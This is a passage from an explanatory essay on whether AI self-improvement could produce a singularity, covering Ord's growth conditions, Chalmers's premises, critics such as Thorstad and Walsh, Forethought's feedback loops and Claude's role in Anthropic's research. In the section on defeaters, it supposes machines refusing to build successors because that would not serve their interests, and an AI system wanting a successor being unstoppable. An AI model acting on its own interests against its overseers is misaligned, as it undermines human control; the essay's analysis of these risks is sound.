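- the times that the rounds take add up to a finite total
- the gains in capability add up to more than any finite number

A singularity occurs exactly when the rounds take a finite total time and produce an infinite total gain. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the total gain is finite, capability stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, a finite number of rounds is enough to pass any given level of capability, and those rounds finish before the total time runs out. Capability therefore passes every level before a fixed date.

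Ord names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Solomonoff's series of 2, 1, ½ and so on satisfies it. Rounds that take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, although they also become as short as you like. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gives an example that violates the condition on gains. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

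A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. Ord compares two processes. The first has no singularity, though each round multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability, and round n takes 1/n years. The second has one, though round n adds only 1/n to capability and takes 1/n^1.01 years. A process with a singularity can therefore be far slower at first than one without. If both start from 1, then after four rounds, or about two years, the singular process has reached about 3, while the other has reached a number with 620 digits. Whether the curve has a singularity may therefore be the wrong question for someone who wants to know how capable AI will be in ten years.

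The generation time also differs from the doubling time, which people quote more often. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16. The doubling time falls from three months to about six weeks, then to about three weeks. If the pattern continues, the doubling time will approach zero, but there will be no singularity, because each round will still take three months.

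### A three-month floor

Suppose that Solomonoff's doublings can't take less than three months, because engineers always need that long to manufacture and install new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 45 months in total, and the fifth takes another three. After four years, when the original argument gives infinite speed, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. With a floor of one day, there would be 11 doublings by then, and the computers would be about two thousand times as fast.

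Once the doubling time reaches the three-month floor, growth is still fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold gain, and six years from the start the computers are about 8,000 times as fast as they were.

Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Among the loops that could contribute to self-improvement, developing a new way of printing circuits on chips takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent that keeps rewriting the software around it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless somebody also improved the underlying model.

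Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous equation. They assume that an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay, and show that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the values of λ and β given earlier, the *number* of doublings so far eventually doubles about every six months.

### Whether anyone could see it coming

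Real improvements also arrive at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues model them as random events that become more frequent as capability rises. This randomness doesn't change which exponents lead to a singularity, but it replaces the single date with a range of dates.

One example starts with software whose capability initially doubles every 4.5 months. In the smooth equation without delays, capability becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If progress instead comes in random steps of 1% each, the date has a 90% chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each step is a full doubling, the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Knowing how far the process has got reduces the uncertainty only in proportion to the time remaining, so the forecast doesn't become more precise relative to that time.

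Uncertainty about the exponent matters more. For one plausible spread of estimates, Li and colleagues calculate a 74% chance that the exponent is above the threshold. In those cases the median wait is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 7% chance of exceeding ten years. The *average* wait is infinite, because an exponent barely above the threshold can delay the singularity almost indefinitely, as Moravec's examples showed.

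They also ask how soon an observer could tell such a process from steady exponential growth. They assume the best case, in which the observer has a complete record of the improvements and knows how fast the pace would pick up if it were accelerating. To be wrong no more than 5% of the time, the observer needs about 6.6 months if progress comes in 1% steps, which leaves about ten months on average before the singularity. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs 17.3 months on average, which leaves fewer than two.

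Outside the model, nobody has such a record, and the shape of the curve is also uncertain. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, there will never be a singularity, although anyone who assumed the equation kA^r would expect one. A singularity depends on the whole curve, so no finite stretch of data can establish it or rule it out. Ord recommends tracking generation times and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

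### How an explosion would end

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a maximum capability, and describes an explosion in phases. At first, progress is exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI does more of the work, generations become shorter and the growth rate rises, so capability grows faster than exponentially. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability approaches its maximum and levels off.

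This account assumes that each round improves capability by a fixed proportion. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line during the fast phase.

The standard equation for the last two phases is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term is tiny and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling, the subtracted term cancels half of kA, and at the ceiling it cancels all of kA, so growth stops.

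Many limits could stop an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some things, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Progress might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data long before AI could reason perfectly. Ord concludes that an explosion could stop well short of the limits of intelligence, and that different explosions might stop at different levels.

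Forethought estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI research is automated, before reaching its limits. With a doubling every three months, as in the example above, this would take about 5 to 13 years. People could therefore live through years of very rapid change even if growth eventually levelled off.

Progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond to each development, even though the growth curve had kept the same shape.

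### What the curve measures

All these models assume that capability is a number, and the choice of number can change the shape of the curve. For example, a post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time.

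How strongly this suggests diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. The same programs therefore improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Walsh makes the same objection to claims that intelligence will grow exponentially, since growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on another.

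A true singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Plotting the logarithm instead of the quantity can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it is singular.

Some changes of scale, however, remove a singularity. Suppose that an AI system gets 99% of its tasks right, so it makes about one mistake in every hundred tasks. At 99.9%, it makes one in every thousand. If it one day reaches 100%, the average time between failures becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. A graph of the time between failures goes to infinity, while a graph of accuracy rises from 99.9% to 100%.

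Physicists met the same problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of one contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre. Ord suggests drawing the same distinction for AI. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

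A singularity in efficiency could also, in principle, leave AI worse than people at some things. Even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that nobody can grade automatically.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li and colleagues recount.

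Such a curve had a reasonable mechanism behind it, since more people have more ideas and better technology can support more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the population had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the equation with r = 2.

On such a curve, the population doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. About three billion people were alive in 1960, 66 years before the singularity. For November 2025, one year before it, the curve gives a population of about 200 billion, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

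The population stopped following the curve when people began to have fewer children, even though technology kept improving. It couldn't have followed the curve to the end anyway. Children need well over a decade to grow up and have children of their own, and by Ord's theorem, a population with a minimum generation length can't become infinite by any date.

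## Why strong AI does not entail a singularity

Growth models such as dA/dt = kA^r start from AI systems that already do most AI research. Someone has to build those systems first, and they then have to get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Strong AI could arrive without self-improving machines, and it could then fail to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Growing an AI from a seed

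One plan for building strong AI does depend on self-improvement. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It would start with minimal intelligence and eventually reach or exceed human intelligence. The programmers would only have to create the right starting conditions.

Chalmers accepts that this could work in principle. A system far below the human level could start the process if it could design a somewhat better system, which could then do the same. But the clearest example he knows of a mind that could create a better one is the human mind. He also mentions the "Gödel machine", AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber argued that such machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers replied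 in 2012 that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that so many early learning programs improved for a while and then stalled that AI researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of thinking a machine could improve itself without limit. AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest to succeeding at self-improvement, but they too stalled after seeming to work well at first.

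Alan Turing's similar plan of 1950 doesn't require self-improvement. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers would take fifty years to write a human-level program by hand, so he suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it instead. The machine would learn a great deal, as children do, without having to redesign how it learned. Today's leading AI systems are closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI.

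### Routes that don't need self-improvement

Chalmers lists four ways people might reach strong AI: writing the program by hand, machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation. None of them requires the AI to redesign itself along the way. In machine learning, researchers write a learning algorithm, run it on a large body of data and test the result. If the result is poor, they change the algorithm, collect more data or train a bigger network. Walsh found that most of the gains in the systems of 2016 had come from larger data sets and deeper networks, and that better algorithms had taken people a great deal of work. He still expected machines to surpass people, though "we might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves". Brain emulation would avoid the design problem by copying a brain that already works.

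Evolution produced human intelligence without any animal redesigning its own brain. Chalmers infers that people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence at that level in far less time. In his 2012 reply he gave this argument a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if it did, any intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where it had succeeded.

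Seed AI is therefore the only one of these plans that needs self-improvement. Human researchers might need help from AI for the final steps, but that help wouldn't have to make progress rapid. If AI tools save researchers a tenth of their time, the work goes about 11% faster, which is far short of an explosion. Laboratories now rely on these tools so heavily that we'll probably never find out whether people could have reached strong AI alone.

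### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Whether strong AI would bring about a singularity is a harder question. Chalmers argues from three named premises that it would.

Anyone who expects strong AI already accepts the *equivalence premise*, which is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.

The *extension premise* is that AI more intelligent than any human, which Chalmers calls AI+, will follow soon after strong AI. He argues that people will probably reach strong AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since making an emulation more accurate only makes it more like the original brain. Machine learning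 probably is extendible, because if one training run produces a human-level system, a longer run or a better algorithm should produce a more intelligent one. Chalmers adds that even a method that isn't extendible could help people find one that is, for instance by letting them run emulated scientists on faster computers.

The *amplification premise* is that superintelligence will follow soon after AI+. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ can create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on. Each system exceeds its creator by at least δ, so enough steps will reach superintelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations.

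The argument for a singularity works only if each machine is a better designer than the one before. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion. If it fails, the gain in intelligence per generation might shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and keep halving. Even after infinitely many generations, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than at the start.

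Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of machine, through perhaps a hundred generations. To get from "eventually" to "soon", he also assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, so that each step takes less time than the step from people to AI+.

He offers another version of the argument to readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. They need only accept that some ability improves itself in this way, and that other abilities people care about improve with it. His example is programming, which might qualify because a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. Some kinds of reasoning would probably improve too, but a machine could become vastly better at programming without becoming any better at making peace.

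### Where a believer in strong AI can stop

Someone who accepts strong AI can still deny the explosion by rejecting the amplification premise, and the obvious way to do that is to doubt the proportionality thesis. Hall explains why this is consistent. If people can create an AI that is their equal, that AI could create another equal to itself. It doesn't follow that either people or the AI could keep creating better ones without limit.

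A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that shows the same gap. In it, a "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching people to teach is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still. The conclusion is that there would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

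Nobody expects an explosion in teaching ability, in which each generation of teachers trains a better one. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher in the first place, and that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily have pupils who teach 10% better. The limits of the human brain might also make the gains shrink. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that engineers can give a machine more memory or a new design, while a teacher has to work with the brains that pupils already have. That difference is real, but it removes only the limits of the human brain as a possible cause of shrinking gains, and leaves the others.

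People can also accept all three premises and not expect superintelligence, because Chalmers qualifies each of them with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His list has two groups:

- *Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
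- *Motivational defeaters* are a lack of desire to build the next system, or an active effort to prevent it.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Governments might ban the research, although cadets and staff at West Point told him that the US government wouldn't, for fear that another country would get there first. The machines might refuse to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that a successor wouldn't serve their interests. An AI+ system that badly wanted to build a better one might be unstoppable if it were the first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to hold it back.

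Chalmers thinks that an explosion of several important abilities is likely if no defeater intervenes. In 2012 he wrote that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

### The best reasons to expect an explosion

I. J. Good's reasoning is still the core of the case that strong AI would lead to a singularity. Strong AI can do the intellectual work that people do, which includes designing AI. A machine that could handle accounts, contracts and deliveries but was very bad at AI research would fall well short of general ability.

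However, most people cannot do AI research either. Chalmers sets the threshold for strong AI at the average human, whereas Hall estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. Walsh similarly objects that defenders of the intelligence explosion seldom say whether the machine must surpass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. He accepts that there might be a tipping point somewhere on the spectrum of intelligence from cockroaches through mice to humans, but sees no reason why it should be at the human level.

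It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate one human researcher, but once a machine can do research, its owners can copy it. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the singularity hypothesis against recent critics. In a discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini imagines a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with Ava's ideas and training, but they could retrain and think of new ideas, as engineers do. If the company hired more people instead, it would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava. He concludes that twice as many copies would do roughly twice as much research.

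A reader replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots, and that asking ChatGPT for ideas five times doesn't make the final ideas five times as good. The disagreement is partly about the number of Avas. Ten might well be worth ten good engineers, but a million are much less likely to be worth a million. A company could also run several different models for more variety, though probably not a million of them.

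Yudkowsky stresses that people have improved their tools, schools and sciences for thousands of years, but the brain that does the inventing has stayed much the same. An AI could change the system that makes its discoveries. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as expecting in 2008 that, past a critical point, self-improvement would reach superintelligence in weeks or less.

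Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) sets out and criticises a more detailed model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In this model, the rate at which intelligence rises is the amount of skilled design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumes that a more intelligent AI contributes more effort and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. On these assumptions, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months.

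Hall also compares humans with chimpanzees and Neanderthals. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, and they live in a small part of the world. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Hall infers that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold and gained a general ability to learn. He argues that the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn, and that anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them.

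This is good evidence that a small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence for a rapid explosion, because modern humans lived for tens of thousands of years after crossing Hall's threshold before any began farming.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Together, these reasons make it likely that strong AI would add a great deal of labour to AI research. But an intelligence explosion also requires the extra labour to outpace the growing difficulty of the work, and the philosopher Thorstad mainly disputes that it would. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level, but denies that its intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

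He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and take the bait easily. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The chip industry kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

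Thorstad concedes that machines doing research might cope better than humans with the huge amount a modern scientist has to learn, but he holds that the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Even a slight fall in productivity would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

The chip industry's record can support either side. Doubling chips' power became eighteen times as hard, but companies kept doing it by adding effort. Human societies can't add effort indefinitely, since they eventually run out of researchers and money. But if AI systems do the research, each advance can supply more or better researchers for the next. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

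*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has since developed this reply. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for instance, help people write better software, which can help them design the next chips. Automating research strengthens these links and also offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Growth explodes if the combined effect is strong enough, so the dispute is about how strong it is. Thorstad's examples can't settle this, because people did nearly all the research in them.

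In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the computer scientist and writer Ramez Naam calculates how gains could shrink if designing a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then make a successor only about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next would gain 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence. The essayist Gwern quotes another version of the passage, in which the new AI is only 70% as intelligent as its creator. The 40% and 70% figures both come from the square root of two, about 1.41. An AI that had to design a mind from nothing would reach 1.41 times the team's intelligence, which is 70% of its own. It could instead start from its own design, which gives the 40% gain.

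The ceiling in Naam's calculation also depends on giving each AI one attempt of fixed length. Suppose instead that work accumulates, so that reaching level N takes a total of N² units of work, and an AI at level N does N units a year. Intelligence then rises by one level every two years indefinitely. Naam would still be right that there is no takeoff, because the growth is linear.

### The slowest part of the work

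A single bottleneck can hold back a process even if everything else speeds up. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a computation can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Self-improvement might depend on mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he doesn't expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

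Luuk simulated one bottleneck, the time it takes to test a hypothesis. Agents searched for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but they couldn't make the tests faster. In a setting meant to resemble digital work, each test took one unit of time, and an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in about nine units. In a setting meant to resemble physical experiments, each test took a hundred units, and the same agent needed about nine hundred.

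The model leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent researcher would devise a quicker test. Luuk also accepts that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, and much AI research consists of running programs on computers. Training large models and manufacturing chips still take time, however. These bottlenecks make the most extreme timetables, such as superintelligence within hours, hard to believe, but they are less of an obstacle to a burst of progress lasting a few years.

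### One observation about Turing

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things made the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important.

Thorstad finds two faults with Chalmers's Turing example. First, it is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still to be made, so it can't show that large returns will continue through a hundred generations of machines. Second, Chalmers infers the ability to design machines from intelligence, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, at least in that the example gives very little support to a claim about the distant future.

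Bostrom's historical evidence has a similar weakness. He argues that recalcitrance falls by supposing that AI systems doubled in capability every eighteen months while researchers put in roughly constant effort, but effort in the chip industry rose enormously. Thorstad also doubts that hardware is a good measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

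He adds that performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting has at best risen linearly while computing power grew exponentially, and that nobody has proposed a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially in recent years, is now a candidate. But as with chess ratings, the same progress could be linear on a different scale.

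These criticisms weaken the arguments for an explosion but don't prove that it won't happen. Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained explosive growth is so implausible at the outset that only strong evidence should make anyone expect it, and he hasn't found such evidence.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by distinguishing a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the objections have much less force against the weak version, and that this version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth. A talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* took a similar position, rejecting the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but treating rapid self-improvement over a short period as a credible danger.

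A milder hypothesis resolves some of the disagreement. Suppose strong AI led to five years of very fast progress, which made the best systems ten times as capable before the easy ideas ran out. Thorstad would be right that growth didn't continue through many orders of magnitude, but his opponents would also be right that people had only five years to prepare for what came next.

### Learning better and learning to learn better

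Walsh thinks that defenders of the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't also learn to invent a better learning algorithm. People, too, can get better at a particular task far more easily than they can get better at learning in general, and average scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century.

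This is a strong objection to the idea that any impressive AI system will start to improve itself. It has less force against strong AI, which could recognise speech and also do an AI researcher's job. But if it did the job only as well as people do, progress might be as slow and difficult as it has been for them. Copies and faster computers would help, but the fishing analogy again raises the question of how much.

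He also argues that faster computers can't solve every problem. For some problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that even exponential improvements in speed soon fall behind, and others have no general solution at all. People face the same limits, though, so a machine might still become much better than people at the problems they care about.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves described another obstacle, the "complexity brake", in a 2011 essay. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the essay's argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent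 from scratch. Allen thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

The brake might well slow down neuroscience, but an AI system doesn't need a complete theory of its own mind to build a better one. Chalmers made this point in 2012 against another critic, noting that machine learning can take a very different route from human intelligence. Engineers can train systems that they don't understand and keep the ones that work best. Complexity would still slow AI progress if it also made trial and error harder, and Thorstad's evidence gives some reason to expect that.

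### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Improvement might also stop because nothing better is possible. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, starts with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. A perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn. A player that had learned it could become a million times as fast without becoming more intelligent, because its play could not get any better.

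Chess has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could find it by searching every game to the end. Chess programs can therefore keep improving towards a limit they never reach. The real world is far more complex than chess, but there may be a similar limit on how well an agent can perform in it. The Legg-Hutter intelligence score runs from zero to one, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, but better agents could get increasingly close to its score.

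An upper limit on intelligence would prevent an intelligence explosion only if people were already near it. Hutter doubts that we are but can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible level. Small gains near the limit might still matter. Hutter compares them with sporting contests, in which a split second can decide who wins everything.

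Speed would matter even if intelligence had an upper limit. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. The human scientists might have been able to reach all of its ideas given time, but he thinks it would still be at least as far ahead of us as we are of dogs. A limit on intelligence could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion but still allow a speed explosion.

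### Forecasts that have aged badly

Much scepticism about the singularity has really been scepticism about strong AI. Fisher and Severini point out that the philosopher Margaret Boden spent most of the singularity chapter in her 2018 introduction to AI on the obstacles to reaching AGI. Allen's essay was also mainly a forecast about strong AI. He thought AI research was not improving exponentially and was unlikely to speed up. It did speed up, and by 2026 AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures even though neuroscientists still lacked a detailed account of how brains think.

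Walsh predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, which puts it between 2046 and 2056. Even Chalmers, who took the singularity seriously, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Recent forecasts are much earlier. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) cites one model's forecast of fully automated AI programmers by 2031 and a forecasting site's estimate of 2033 for a strong form of AGI. Some of the think tank's scholars believe that AGI already exists under looser definitions.

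Allen's picture of AI research is thus out of date and Walsh's dates look late, but events haven't refuted their arguments about what would happen next. The complexity brake might still slow a superhuman research programme, and better performance at a task might still not bring better methods of learning. Thorstad didn't forecast when strong AI would come, so its early arrival wouldn't refute him. A writer who correctly predicted strong AI could still be wrong about the explosion, since the equivalence premise can be true while the amplification premise is false.

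### Either one without the other

A singularity in the sense of accelerating change could happen without strong AI. Suppose one AI system designs drugs, another designs chips and a third runs chemical experiments, and each does its job far better than any person but is useless at everything else. Suppose also that scientists share their data and programs so freely that a discovery in one field is used in another within days. Technology could then change fast and deeply enough to transform human life irreversibly, as Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires. He expected strong AI to be part of that change, but his definition doesn't require it.

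People might also become more intelligent themselves. Chalmers considers genetic changes, drugs, surgery, implants and education, and thinks enhanced people might find ways to enhance themselves further. He expects the brain's speed and structure to limit them as long as they keep a biological core, so this would probably be only the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

Hanson has argued that ordinary growth in human intelligence and culture would eventually lead to superintelligence without an AI explosion. Average IQ has been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculates that 300 years at that rate would add only 90 points, enough to surpass today's most intelligent people, but not by as much as those people surpass a mouse.

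Strong AI could also transform society without improving itself. Hall imagines a human-level program whose software never gets better. If computers became a thousand times faster over ten years, as he expected, the same program could complete a university course, including all the homework, in ten minutes. It could research and write a book in two or three hours, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Many professions could hardly continue unchanged, even though no machine had designed a more intelligent successor.

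## What AI's use in AI research shows so far

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from research that people did. AI systems now do a large share of the work at some of the companies that build them, which provides some direct evidence of how well AI can improve AI.

### Three loops and their delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the *software* loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and everything else about a model except the computers it runs on. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots mine and transport raw materials and build more factories.

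The loops differ in how long one round of improvement takes. Training a leading model takes about three months, though finishing work such as fine-tuning takes much less. Chipmakers need many months to fit new technology into their factories and then print a stock of chips, and building a factory takes years.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
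|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 100,000-fold, with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. In a separate study of software, it estimated the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design more than doubles output. An explosion that stalled in software could still resume later, and more slowly, through chips. Forethought gives all three loops together a 90% chance of accelerating.

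A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. Computer hardware was well above that threshold, with each doubling of effort bringing about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This fits Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in effort in the chip industry. That rise is a little over four doublings, and chips doubled in power about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought expects lower returns from thinking alone, since the historical figure also includes spending on equipment.

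A loop can also run for decades without speeding up. Naam's example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The doubling time stayed roughly constant. But people did the thinking at Intel, while most of the recent evidence is about the software loop, where AI has begun to do some of the thinking.

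### What Claude does at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, under all the standard economic models he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

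In March, the company also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued its AI tools as highly as having employees who did everything, meetings included, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

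Anthropic's experiments are more informative than its polls. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

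Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the performance gap between poor supervision and ideal training. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

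Claude's judgement about what to try next is less impressive. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

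### METR's estimate of the pace

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. To find out, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it free access to their models.

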